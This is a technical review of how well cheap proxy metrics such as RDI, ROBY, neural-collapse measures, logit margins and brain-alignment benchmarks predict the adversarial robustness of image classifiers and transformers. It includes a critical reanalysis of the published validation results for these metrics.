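CNS-Bench tests classifiers on gradual image changes that are not designed to fool a particular model. Dünkel and colleagues used an image generator to apply 14 changes, such as snow, fog, cartoon style and painting style, at five strengths each. They discarded images that no longer showed the right object and tested more than 40 classifiers on the rest.

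For some shifts, the ranking changed with strength. A standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other architectures under mild painting style but more under strong painting style. The ranking also changed with the type of shift. Models failed gradually as snow increased, while many failures under cartoon style occurred abruptly at one strength. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have started labeling images as "comic book", an ImageNet class.

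They summarise each model by its relative corruption error. For a given shift, this is the increase in errors over the unshifted images, summed over strengths $s$ and divided by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\frac{\sum_s\left(E_s^{f}-E_0^{f}\right)}{\sum_s\left(E_s^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_0^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

Averaged over shifts, ViT-B/16 scored 0.926 and DeiT3-B/16 scored 0.610, where lower is better. Both are vision transformers of similar size, and they differ mainly in their training recipe. The two convolutional networks fell between them, with 0.790 for ResNet-152 and 0.686 for ConvNeXt. The gap between the two transformers was therefore larger than any gap between a transformer and a convolutional network.

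The ranking also depends on how error is defined. ConvNeXt's accuracy fell from 93% without a shift to 79% at the strongest shift, and DeiT3's fell from 91% to 79%. ConvNeXt was at least as accurate at every strength, so it ranks higher if one counts all errors (0.359 against 0.396, again relative to AlexNet). DeiT3 ranks higher on the relative measure because it started with lower accuracy and lost less of it. A proxy might match only one of these rankings.

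The choice of attack budget can also change the comparison. Bai and colleagues' undefended transformer beat the ResNet at a budget of 0.001, but both failed completely at 4/255. One remedy is to plot accuracy over a range of budgets, as *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) does for 55 convolutional networks and transformers. A model whose curve lies above another's is more robust to that attack at every budget in the range. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget, so there is no single ranking for a proxy to match.

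### Why image and text results share no unit

A pixel budget makes image classifiers comparable because it is measured on the image, outside the model. A change of 4/255 is the same change to the photograph whether a ResNet or a vision transformer receives it. Croce and Hein's definition of a budget allows any distance between inputs, so in principle one could choose a distance for text.

The obvious ways to limit changes to a text do not correspond to a pixel budget. Tokens are discrete, so a token cannot change by 4/255. One can count replaced tokens instead, but a single replacement may reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "now" replaces "not" in "do not open the valve". Small pixel changes are useful for testing because they leave the correct answer unchanged, which small text edits may not do.

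Another option is to perturb the token vectors, which vary continuously, but most perturbed vectors would not correspond to any text a user could type. The relative change that a given budget allows would also depend on the scale of the model's vectors. In a language model with RMSNorm, one can double the scale of the whole residual stream, including the token vectors, without changing any output. A budget of 1 would then allow half as large a change relative to the vectors.

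Attacks on chatbots are usually limited in a different way, such as by the number of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Doubling the attempts raises a chatbot's failure rate, much as doubling $\varepsilon$ lowers a classifier's robust accuracy, but a number of attempts can't be converted into an equivalent number of grey levels.

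Language models can still be compared with one another if they are tested with the same harmful requests, the same attacker with the same number of attempts, and the same judge. A language model that accepts images could also be compared with a ResNet by having both classify the same photographs under the same limit on pixel changes. Their results would be directly comparable, but only for image handling, and much of the language model's result might depend on the separate network that usually encodes its images.

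Researchers can also compare how well a proxy works in each family without comparing the scores themselves. Suppose a proxy's ranking has a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.7 with AutoAttack results among image classifiers and 0.1 with attack results among language models. These figures have no units, so they can be compared, and they would be evidence that the proxy tracks robustness in image classifiers but hardly at all in language models. The two sets of models would need a similar spread of robustness, because models that differ greatly are easier to rank than models that are nearly alike.

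## Validation studies of class-separation metrics

The Robustness Difference Index (RDI) scores a classifier by how tightly it groups the inputs of each class and how far apart it keeps the groups. Two papers have compared such scores with attack results, one by Song and colleagues, who introduced RDI, and one by Talluri, who used a modified version. Both report close agreement and list results for each model, so readers can recompute the agreement and check whether a simpler measure, such as clean accuracy, matches the attack results as closely.

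### How RDI measures separation

To compute RDI, run ordinary test inputs through a classifier with $K$ classes and collect one vector $E(x)$ per input. Group the inputs by the class the model predicts. Let $\bar E_k$ be the average vector of the $n_k$ inputs in group $k$, and let $\bar E_0$ be the average of the $K$ group centres. Song and colleagues define the spread within classes and the distance between classes as

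$$\mathrm{IntraD}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1{n_k}\sum_{x\in k}\|E(x)-\bar E_k\|,\qquad \mathrm{InterD}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\bar E_k-\bar E_0\|,$$

and combine them into

$$\mathrm{RDI}=\frac{\mathrm{InterD}-\mathrm{IntraD}}{\max(\mathrm{InterD},\mathrm{IntraD})}.$$

The RDI lies between −1 and 1. When InterD is larger than IntraD, as it was for every model in the experiments, the formula reduces to $1-\mathrm{IntraD}/\mathrm{InterD}$. An RDI of 0.4 then means that the spread within classes is 60% of the distance between classes.

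RDI forms its groups from predicted labels because these show where the model's decision boundaries lie. Its value therefore doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct. Swapping the names "cat" and "dog" on an accurate classifier's outputs would make it get nearly every cat and dog wrong but leave its RDI unchanged. Song and colleagues therefore restrict the metric to models that classify reasonably well.

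RDI also averages over classes, whereas an attacker only needs to cross the nearest class boundary. Suppose a ten-class model keeps eight classes far apart but barely separates the other two, cats and dogs. Its RDI can still be high, although a fifth of the images may be very easy to push into the wrong class.

The metric replaces ROBY, which Jin and colleagues published in 2022. For each pair of classes, ROBY adds the two spreads and subtracts the distance between the centres, so lower values should mean greater robustness. It first rescales each quantity within the model so that the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Song and colleagues say this is why its scores can't be compared between models. For example, if the distances between class centres are 10, 10.5 and 11 in one model and 1, 5.5 and 10 in another, both sets become 0, 0.5 and 1, even though the second model has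 two classes much closer together than any in the first.

They found two further problems with ROBY. It measures spread as the distance from points to their class centre, but separation as the distance between centres, so the two have unequal weight in the score. It is also slow with many classes because it compares every pair. On a dataset with 200 classes, which make 19,900 pairs, ROBY took 220 seconds and RDI took 9.

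### Rankings in the original study

Song and colleagues tested six convolutional networks (AlexNet, MobileNetV2, two ResNets and two DenseNets) on four image datasets. On a fifth dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, they added a vision transformer. They averaged the results of four attacks on each image model. Three of the attacks use gradients (PGD, random-start FGSM and Carlini–Wagner), and the fourth, Square Attack, is a gradient-free search that is also part of AutoAttack. They also tested five speech-recognition models on spoken commands, using one audio attack.

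Their tables allow a count of how many pairs of models each measure puts in a different order from adversarial accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that a model still classifies correctly:

| Dataset | Pairs of models | Misordered by RDI | Misordered by ROBY | Misordered by clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
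| CIFAR-100 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 21 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Speech commands | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

RDI has a Kendall's $\tau$ of 1 on every dataset. ROBY orders 53 of the 91 pairs correctly, not much better than chance.

On the two hardest image datasets, though, RDI adds almost nothing to clean accuracy. Clean accuracy alone orders the CIFAR-100 models perfectly by robustness and misorders only one pair on Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121. It does badly on MNIST because the six models all score between 98.5% and 99.2%, which makes their order mostly noise.

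The CIFAR-10 and speech results are better evidence for RDI. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet had the lowest clean accuracy (80.8%) but the highest RDI and adversarial accuracy. It ranked last on both RDI and adversarial accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Its RDI ranking therefore changed with its adversarial accuracy ranking, which could not have happened if RDI merely favoured certain designs.

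These data don't quite support a perfect ranking. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 have RDIs of 0.4419 and 0.4454 and adversarial accuracies of 18.8% and 20.3%. The tables give one value per model and no error bars, so it is unclear whether such close pairs would keep their order after retraining. The order also depends slightly on averaging the attacks, since RDI misorders one of the 15 CIFAR-10 pairs under Square Attack alone.

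In a separate test, Song and colleagues trained the networks against PGD, and almost all of them had a higher RDI than their ordinary versions. This result is more relevant to practice than the rankings of undefended networks, because people who need a robust model will be choosing among defended ones. But it shows only that RDI usually rises when a network becomes much more robust, not that it can rank defended networks against each other.

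RDI's thirtyfold speedup over PGD is an average over the six convolutional networks. The speedup was about 3-fold for AlexNet and 33-fold for DenseNet-161. The average excludes the vision transformer because it was tested on only one dataset. RDI needs one forward pass per input, while PGD needs a forward and a backward pass at every step. The speedup therefore grows with the number of PGD steps, and Song and colleagues used few steps.

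### Attacks too weak for the budget

On CIFAR-10, PGD took ten steps of 0.0025 with a perturbation budget of 0.1, on pixel values from 0 to 1. The attack could therefore move each pixel at most 0.025 from its starting value, a quarter of the budget. If it started at the original image, it never tested a perturbation larger than 0.025, which is below the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). If it started at a random permitted point, it explored only a small region around that point.

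Square Attack, which had only 200 steps on CIFAR-10 instead of the 5,000 queries that AutoAttack allows, fooled all six networks more often than PGD did. This suggests that PGD underperformed, because an attack that can follow the gradient should normally beat a short random search.

On RobustBench, an undefended WideResNet has 0.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, and a budget of 0.1 is more than three times as large. The six CIFAR-10 networks in Song and colleagues' main comparison were apparently undefended too, so their true robust accuracies at 0.1 are probably all close to zero. The reported values of 9% to 25% would then mostly be due to failed attacks.

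The evaluation shows that RDI predicts which undefended networks best withstand a short attack. It cannot show that RDI ranks models by robust accuracy, because every model's true robust accuracy is near zero. The ranking may still be meaningful, since an image that survives a weak attack may well lie further from an error than one that does not, and RDI could reflect this difference.

The PGD settings were more sensible for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Ten steps of 0.001 are just enough to cover the budget of 0.01 from the original image, and PGD beat Square Attack on every model. However, these are the two datasets on which clean accuracy explains almost all of the results.

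### The transformers that were already there

Song and colleagues, who invented RDI, tested it on three transformers, one on images and two on speech, and call it applicable to nearly all classification models. Talluri incorrectly says that RDI was validated only on convolutional networks and that its inventors acknowledged this limitation.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the vision transformer had the highest RDI (0.3553) and the highest adversarial accuracy (25.35%) of the seven models. DenseNet-161 came second on both, with 0.2936 and 17.55%. The transformer also had the highest clean accuracy, 79.9% against 74.2% for DenseNet-161, so we can't tell from this one model whether RDI reflects robustness or clean accuracy. Its accuracy lead over DenseNet-161 was 1.8 percentage points under the random-start FGSM and 13.3 under Carlini–Wagner, so the size of the advantage that RDI should reproduce depends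 on the attack.

The speech results are more persuasive. The two transformers had the highest RDIs of the five models (0.606 and 0.628) and the highest adversarial accuracies (45.9% and 48.0%), although they ranked third and last in clean accuracy.

Together the two datasets contain 12 pairs of a transformer and a model of another design, and RDI orders all 12 correctly. However, the transformers were the most robust models on both datasets, so a metric biased towards transformers would also have ordered all 12 correctly. The test could expose such a bias only if it included a transformer that is less robust than some of the convolutional networks. Only one pair, the two speech models, tests ranking within the transformer family, and RDI orders it correctly.

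The tables allow a rough test of whether a given RDI indicates the same robustness in convolutional networks and transformers. If it does, a transformer should fall on the line that relates RDI to adversarial accuracy among the convolutional networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a least-squares line through the six convolutional networks predicts an adversarial accuracy of about 16% at the transformer's RDI, but the transformer reached 25%. On speech, a line through the other three models predicts 42% and 45% for the two transformers, which reached 46% and 48%.

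All three transformers were more robust than predicted from their RDI, by 9 points on images and 3 to 4 points on speech. The model families may follow different curves, or both may follow a single curve that steepens at the top. A single curve is possible because each transformer lies beyond the range of the models used to fit the line, and the Tiny-ImageNet results do steepen at the end. The two sets of results, with six and three data points, are too small to distinguish these explanations.

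The original evidence includes transformers, but too few and too favourably placed to show that RDI transfers to them. Talluri's underlying worry, that the ratio of distances may mix an architecture's typical geometry with a real signal of robustness, remains reasonable.

### A different metric with the same initials

Talluri tested something that shares the abbreviation RDI but not the definition. The name becomes Robustness Diagnostic Index, and the formula becomes

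$$\mathrm{clamp}\left(\frac{d_{\text{inter}}-d_{\text{intra}}}{d_{\text{inter}}+10^{-8}},\,0,\,1\right).$$

Here $d_{\text{intra}}$ is again the average distance from an input to its class centre, but $d_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance from one class centre to another, as in ROBY. The clamp sets negative values to 0.

If ten classes are evenly spaced, any two class centres are $\sqrt{20/9}\approx 1.49$ times as far from each other as each is from the overall centre. A model whose spread is 60% of its InterD would then score 0.40 under the original formula and 0.60 under the new one. When classes are unevenly spaced, the two formulas can rank models differently.

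The vectors also differ. The original vectors have one entry per class, so ten for CIFAR-10, while Talluri uses penultimate-layer features, which have 640 entries in one of the networks tested. In a ReLU network, arbitrary feature scales can therefore affect the score, as in the earlier four-point example.

The change of formula matters for the thresholds, which Talluri fitted on the same ten models used to test the metric. Talluri treats scores above 0.7 as high robustness and scores from 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate. Converting the RDIs of Song and colleagues' six CIFAR-10 networks with the factor of 1.49 gives values from 0.59 to 0.65, the same range Talluri reports for four adversarially trained networks with robust accuracies above 60%. The conversion assumes evenly spaced classes and ignores the different choice of vectors, so the overlap may not be real. Even so, scores from one paper cannot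 be reliably interpreted using the other's thresholds.

The ten test models, taken from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, are eight WideResNets, a ResNeSt and a ResNet-18, all convolutional according to RobustBench. Talluri's experiment therefore has the same limitation that the paper attributes to its predecessor. However, its standard of comparison is much better, because the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack at 8/255 and most of the models have strong defences.

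Talluri reports a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.82 between RDI and AutoAttack. Elsewhere the paper assigns that figure to a pipeline that combines RDI with two checks for misleading gradients, and gives 0.78 for RDI alone. The printed scores and accuracies imply a third value. They misorder three of the 45 pairs, which gives

$$\tau=\frac{42-3}{45}\approx 0.87.$$

These differences amount to one or two pairs of models and would not matter much by themselves. The accuracies are a bigger problem, since three of the ten do not match the leaderboard entries for the models named. The WideResNet-28-10 from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* has a robust accuracy of 60.73%, not 64.58%, which belongs to a much deeper network from the same work. The ResNeSt has 62.79%, not 60.27%. Talluri lists the correct clean accuracy for both models, so the robust accuracies are almost certainly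 the mistake.

In the third case, Talluri lists a WideResNet-70-16 labelled "Pang2022" with 71.07% robust accuracy. On RobustBench, that is the figure for the modified WideResNet of Peng and colleagues, while Pang's own model has 63.35%. The listed clean accuracy also matches Peng's network, so the label may be wrong rather than the robust accuracy.

| Robust accuracies used | Pairs misordered by RDI (of 45) | Kendall's $\tau$ for RDI | Pairs misordered by clean accuracy |
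|---|---|---|---|
| As Talluri prints them | 3 | 0.87 | 8 |
| Two clear errors corrected | 6 | 0.73 | 7 |
| All three replaced | 10 | 0.56 | 8 |

With the printed figures, RDI is clearly a better guide than clean accuracy. Correcting the two clear errors shrinks its advantage to a single pair, and if the third figure is also wrong, clean accuracy is the better guide. One weak model also raises the corrected $\tau$ of 0.73, because nine of the 45 pairs involve the ResNet-18, which trails every other network by more than 17 points and would be ranked last by almost any sensible measure.

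### Separated classes without robustness

These rankings don't show whether separation contributes to a network's robustness. Neural collapse allows a stronger test because it produces networks whose classes are about as well separated as possible.

Neural collapse often appears when training continues long after a network classifies all its training images correctly. The penultimate features of each class shrink towards the class average. The averages themselves, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out evenly, so that for $C$ classes the cosine of the angle between any two approaches

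$$-\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

This is the widest equal spacing that $C$ directions allow, an angle of 96.4 degrees for ten classes. The spread within classes is then close to zero, so RDI computed on the training images would be close to 1. That holds for both versions of the metric, since images with identical features also have identical class scores.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained a VGG and a ResNet-18 for 400 epochs until their classes collapsed. A ten-step PGD attack with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255 then reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise of comparable size hardly disturbed the clusters.

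The attacks moved the images' representations almost all the way to another class's cluster, and the average direction of the images assigned to that class stayed within a few degrees of its original one. Wide separation did not protect these networks, because a pixel change too small to see could move an image's representation across the gap. In terms of the margin bound, the distance to the boundary was large, but the network amplified some input changes more than enough to cross it.

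Su and colleagues found that adversarial training also produced collapse, for both clean and attacked training images, and that the class averages for the two sets of images coincided. An undefended network and an adversarially trained one can therefore both have collapsed classes, even though only the second is robust.

Another training method, TRADES, gave the opposite combination. It trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the output changes under attack:

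$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(\tilde x)\big),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the attacked image and KL measures how far the two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The TRADES networks were robust, but their measures of collapse were about ten times worse than those of the adversarially trained networks, and their class averages never settled into the evenly spaced arrangement. Collapse is therefore neither enough for robustness nor required for it. Both networks were convolutional, so this failure has nothing to do with transfer to a new architecture.

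RDI uses test images, while this collapse occurs on training images. Su and colleagues found that ordinary networks do not collapse in the same way on test images, so the RDI of these networks would be well below 1 and might still be informative. But Su and colleagues also found that robustly trained networks collapse even less on test images. If less collapse meant a lower RDI, this result would contradict Song and colleagues' finding that adversarial training nearly always raises RDI.

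The two results may be compatible. Song and colleagues used vectors with one entry per class and grouped images by predicted label, which keeps misclassified images from widening the clusters. Su and colleagues used penultimate features and trained for so long that the robust networks overfitted, with robust test accuracy below 40%. Computing both measures on the same networks would show which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

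Researchers still build defences on the assumption that separating classes improves robustness. *3D-ANC* (2025), a defence for models that classify three-dimensional point clouds, pushes the class centres towards the evenly spaced arrangement of neural collapse. *CCAR* (2026) rejects that arrangement because it spreads information over all dimensions. CCAR instead gives each class its own block of dimensions, and argues that the nearly empty regions between blocks absorb perturbations. RDI doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of separation because it measures only distances, not which dimensions each class uses.

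RobustBench results give some reason for caution about such defences. Two older entries, *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* and *ClusTR*, whose title refers to clustering, have robust accuracies of 0.28% and 0.00%. An entry that adds a geometric constraint to adversarial training has 53.74%. These are single models, but they fit the pattern that arranging the features does little for robustness unless training also limits how far an attack can move them.

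### Collapse in transformers

Transfer depends partly on whether transformers collapse as convolutional networks do. *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that, for both architectures, the best solution to the training problem is approximately collapsed and approaches full collapse as the network gets deeper. The theorem assumes a penalty on squared weights and, for the most common block design, a penalty that weakens with depth in all but the last layer.

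The idea behind the proof is that skip connections make it cheap to move features around. Suppose a one-dimensional network has to multiply its input by $e^a$. With $L$ residual blocks, each can multiply by $1+a/L$, since $(1+a/L)^L$ approaches $e^a$. Each block then has weight $a/L$, and the total penalty is

$$L\left(\frac aL\right)^2=\frac{a^2}{L},$$

which vanishes as $L$ grows. A deep enough network can therefore put each training example almost anywhere at almost no cost. The best place to put it is wherever the final layer can classify it most easily, which is the collapsed arrangement.

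Súkeník and colleagues confirmed the trend by training ResNets and transformers with 2 to 34 blocks. This is mildly encouraging for comparisons between ResNets and vision transformers, because both tend towards the same geometry and a separation score at least has the same upper end in each. However, depth is a confounder, because adding blocks can tighten the classes in either type of network. The argument does not involve perturbed inputs, so a deeper model may score better without being more robust.

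The theorem requires each input to have one correct label, so it does not extend to ordinary language-model training, where the same opening words can have many correct continuations. Súkeník and colleagues do not expect collapse in general there. A transformer trained to label texts, for instance as spam or not, meets the requirement.

### A calibration curve for each family

As a remedy, Talluri proposes keeping RDI but converting its values separately for convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models. For each family, one would collect some models with known attack results and fit an isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. A new model's RDI would then be converted using its family's curve.

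Calibrating RDI with a separate non-decreasing curve for each family works if RDI ranks models correctly within each family and only the scales differ. It cannot correct a wrong ranking within a family. If model A has a higher RDI than model B in the same family but is less robust, A's calibrated score will still be at least as high as B's.

For Talluri's ten models, with the two clear errors corrected, isotonic regression assigns the same robust accuracy, 62.7%, to all four models with scores from 0.48 to 0.63. Their actual accuracies range from 60.73% to 63.89%, and the one with the highest score is the least robust. Calibration avoids misranking these four models only by leaving them tied.

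Talluri suggests fitting RDI to a model's rank under AutoAttack. If each model family is ranked separately, the best vision transformer and the best convolutional network both rank first even if their robust accuracies differ, so calibrated scores still can't be compared across families. Fitting to robust accuracy at a stated perturbation budget would avoid this problem for image classifiers.

There are also too few vision transformers to fit a useful curve. Talluri suggests trying 5, 10 or 20 models per family, but the CIFAR-10 leaderboard lists only three vision transformers, all from one paper. Their robust accuracies are 56.14%, 57.27% and 57.58%, so the curve would cover less than one and a half percentage points. The main obstacle is training enough transformers at different levels of robustness. Running the attacks is a smaller one. By Talluri's timings, AutoAttack takes about an hour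 and a half on a large WideResNet, so 20 such models would need roughly 30 hours on one GPU, and the same curve would then be used for every later model.

Such a curve might also go out of date quickly. It adjusts for scale only by architecture family, but depth and the training objective also affect how far apart the classes are in a network. A vision transformer with a new training recipe could need a new curve, and it is unclear which curve should apply to a hybrid such as CoAtNet, which combines convolution with attention.

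Even a large set of calibration models would not put scores for language models on the same scale as scores for image classifiers, because attack results for chatbots and image classifiers have no common unit.

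## Surveys of many models

Some researchers compute the same quantity on dozens of pretrained models and correlate it with the models' behaviour. Surveys of this size could show whether a score works on transformers, but one correlation over all the models can mislead when they belong to different architecture families. The following figures are invented:

| Model | Score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
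| Convolutional A | 0.3 | 20% |
| Convolutional B | 0.4 | 30% |
| Convolutional C | 0.5 | 40% |
| Vision transformer D | 0.6 | 10% |
| Vision transformer E | 0.7 | 20% |
| Vision transformer F | 0.8 | 30% |

The score ranks the models of each family perfectly, so Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for the convolutional networks and 1 for the transformers. Pooling the six models gives 15 pairs. The six pairs within a family are in the right order. Of the nine pairs that mix the families, one is in the right order, six are in the wrong order and two have equal robust accuracy. The pooled value is therefore

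$$\tau=\frac{7-6}{15}\approx 0.07.$$

Someone who saw only this figure would discard a score that works in both families, though on a different scale in each.

Pooling can also make a useless score look good. If the scores stay the same but the convolutional networks have robust accuracies of 30%, 20% and 10% and the transformers 60%, 50% and 40%, the score ranks the models within each family in exactly the wrong order. The pooled $\tau$ is still 0.2, and Pearson's $r$, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, is 0.54. Both are positive only because the transformers have higher scores and higher robust accuracy than the convolutional networks.

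This effect does not shrink as surveys include more models. With two large families of equal size, about half of all pairs contain one model from each. A score that identified the more robust family but ordered the models within each at random would have a $\tau$ of about 0.5, and a simple count of attention layers could match that.

### Feature binding in 26 encoders

One survey shows how much a few models can contribute to a pooled correlation. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) tested 26 vision encoders on binding, the ability to represent which shape is in which position. Each encoder had to match a picture of simple shapes to another with the same arrangement in different colours. This task measures neither accuracy on photographs nor robustness. The sample had 21 vision transformers, three ResNet-50s and two ConvNeXts, trained with seven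 kinds of objective.

Global geometry did not predict binding. Binding had a correlation of 0.10 with the participation ratio and 0.11 with isotropy, defined here as the share of variance outside the largest principal direction. Its correlation with a local version of isotropy, computed among each image's nearest neighbours, was 0.02.

A measure of sensitivity called the Jacobian effective rank did much better, correlating with binding at 0.69. An encoder's Jacobian is the matrix of its features' responses to tiny changes in each pixel, and the matrix's singular values give the strength of the response along independent directions. Chung and Kim define the effective rank as the participation ratio of these singular values, averaged over images. It is high when an encoder responds about equally to many kinds of change.

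That figure depends partly on the three ResNet-50s, which had the three highest binding scores and effective ranks. Among the 21 transformers alone, the published per-model values give a correlation of only about 0.47, so the share of variance explained falls from 47% to 22%.

The drop is larger in a second test, which measured the Jacobian on random noise instead of photographs. The correlation was 0.62 over all 26 encoders but −0.02 among the transformers. The pooled correlation came from the five convolutional networks, because the ResNet-50s were high on both measures and the ConvNeXts were low on both. It therefore can't be applied to the transformers, which make up most of the sample.

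Chung and Kim attribute the differences to training objectives, since the effective rank was similar in all the architectures before training. The sample cannot fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture, because the only encoders trained to decorrelate their features, which had the best binding scores, were both ResNet-50s. A test on 13 versions of CLIP gives cleaner evidence, because all were vision transformers with the same objective. Their effective rank had a correlation of 0.69 with their ability to choose the right caption for a photograph over a subtly wrong one.

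The Jacobian effective rank is still not a robustness metric, because it is a ratio that discards the size of the response. Multiplying every singular value by 100 would let a small pixel change move the representation 100 times as far but would leave the effective rank unchanged. The margin bound depends on the size of an output's response. Computing the effective rank also takes 5 to 10 minutes per model, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for the geometric statistics.

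### Logit margins and attacks on single images

Evidence about attacks is strongest for individual images within one model. The input margin of an image, $d_{\text{in}}$, is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. Finding it requires an attack. The logit margin, $d_{\text{out}}$, is the gap between the two highest logits, and the model computes it in one forward pass. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model margin-consistent if the two margins put all images in the same order:

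$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1)\le d_{\text{in}}(x_2)\iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1)\le d_{\text{out}}(x_2).$$

They prove that logit margins can identify vulnerable images exactly when the model is margin-consistent. If it is, then for every perturbation budget, some threshold on the logit margin separates the images whose classification an attack could change from the rest. If it is not, at least one budget has no such threshold. Suppose a perturbation of 0.02 is enough to make the model misclassify one image, while another image needs 0.05, but the first has the larger logit margin. At a budget of 0.03, only the first is vulnerable, yet any threshold that flags it also flags the second.

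Limiting how steeply the logit gap changes does not guarantee this. If the gap changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, the two images can have logit margins of up to 0.2 and 0.5, so they could have margins of 0.2 and 0.1, which reverses the order. Ngnawé and colleagues suspect that consistency arises when a network stretches distances by about the same factor near every image, at least in the direction of the decision boundary.

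They tested 19 CIFAR-10 models and 13 CIFAR-100 models, all trained to resist attacks. To estimate the input margins, they ran FAB, the minimum-perturbation attack in AutoAttack, on all 10,000 test images. Kendall's $\tau$ between the logit margins and input margins was 0.68 to 0.82 for 17 of the CIFAR-10 models and 0.74 to 0.85 for the CIFAR-100 models. The logit margin is a good guide to which images are vulnerable to attack, at least in defended models. In an undefended model, nearly every image is close to being misclassified, so the images differ little in vulnerability.

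The two exceptions, with $\tau$ of 0.28 and 0.43, were WideResNets trained with methods that explicitly enlarge input margins. Such training may weaken the link between the two margins, but two models are too few to show this. One of them had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19, so weak consistency does not imply weak robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images to estimate the input margin from each model's penultimate features. This raised $\tau$ to 0.57 and 0.62, so the features contained information about vulnerability that was absent from the logit margin.

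In the published results, three of the CIFAR models are XCiT vision transformers, and their $\tau$ values of 0.71, 0.75 and 0.81 are well within the range for convolutional networks. On ImageNet, a vision transformer with convolutional first layers had a $\tau$ of 0.63, while four ResNets had values from 0.73 to 0.78. The logit margin therefore ranks images by vulnerability in both convolutional networks and vision transformers, though perhaps slightly less well in the ImageNet transformer.

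Ranking images within a model does not make logit margins comparable between models. For each CIFAR-10 model, Ngnawé and colleagues report the threshold that catches 95% of the images vulnerable at a budget of 8/255:

| Model | Robust accuracy | Kendall's $\tau$ | Logit-margin threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 36.9% | 0.75 | 11.04 |
| ResNet-18, newer training method | 51.1% | 0.82 | 1.20 |
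| WideResNet-28-10 | 67.7% | 0.73 | 2.02 |
| XCiT-S12 (transformer) | 56.1% | 0.75 | 2.19 |
| XCiT-M12 (transformer) | 57.3% | 0.71 | 3.01 |

An image with a logit margin of 5 counts as vulnerable in the first ResNet-18 and as safe in the second. The two models have the same architecture, but their thresholds differ ninefold, and both transformers' thresholds fall between them. In these examples, training alone can evidently change the scale of the logits more than switching from convolution to attention does.

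Ngnawé and colleagues deal with this by calibrating each model separately. They attack a small random sample, choose the threshold that best reproduces its robust accuracy, and apply it to the rest of the test set. With 300 attacked images, the average error was below 2 percentage points for most CIFAR models. This may save few attacks, because attacking 300 images and counting those still classified correctly already gives an average error of about 2.3 points when robust accuracy is 50%.

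### Human alignment and robust accuracy

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel asked whether models that resemble human and animal vision are more robust to adversarial attacks. They compared 144 ImageNet classifiers on 105 benchmarks from BrainScore, a library of tests of this resemblance. Its neural benchmarks compare a model's activations with recordings from the visual cortex, and its behavioural benchmarks compare the model's answers with people's. Its engineering benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on ordinary, corrupted or otherwise altered images.

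The researchers then ran AutoAttack with budgets of a quarter, half and one grey level. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in robust accuracy that a straight-line fit to the average benchmark score explains:

| Benchmarks averaged | $R^2$ at 0.25/255 | $R^2$ at 0.5/255 | $R^2$ at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 0.094 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| Behavioural | 0.057 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Engineering | 0.194 | 0.074 | 0.023 |

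In the engineering results, accuracy on ordinary and altered images explained 19% of the variation in robust accuracy at the smallest budget and only 2% at the largest. In a sample like this one, a proxy that takes little compute could track accuracy on those images perfectly and still be almost useless for predicting accuracy under attack.

Adversarially trained models probably explain part of the decline. At a perturbation of one grey level, most undefended models are likely to have very low robust accuracy, so the few adversarially trained models account for much of the remaining variation. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which would weaken a positive correlation. Mixing defended and undefended models can therefore distort a pooled correlation, just as mixing architectures can.

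Some individual benchmarks did better than the averages. At one grey level, the best neural benchmark measured how well a model's activations predict responses to natural textures in V2, an early area of the visual cortex. Measures of whether a model classifies by shape instead of texture also did relatively well. Hoak and colleagues call these benchmarks strong predictors, but the colour scale of their chart runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, and a rank correlation of 0.4 explains 16% of the variation in ranks. Picking the best of many benchmarks also inflates the top correlation. With 144 models, the best of 105 unrelated benchmarks would reach a correlation of a little over 0.2 by chance.

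When Hoak and colleagues plotted the models by their benchmark scores, the robust ones formed a tight cluster. They take this as evidence that a specific kind of alignment leads to robustness. However, adversarial training could produce both the robustness and the similar scores. Separate results for defended and undefended models would help decide between the two explanations. The paper also doesn't report separate correlations for transformers and for convolutional networks, which make up most of the sample.

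The survey excluded seven models with an artificial visual cortex at the front because AutoAttack could not run properly on them. Earlier work had presented models of this design as evidence that brain-like vision is more robust. Hoak and colleagues suspect that these models had seemed more robust than they were because the attacks used to test them were weak.

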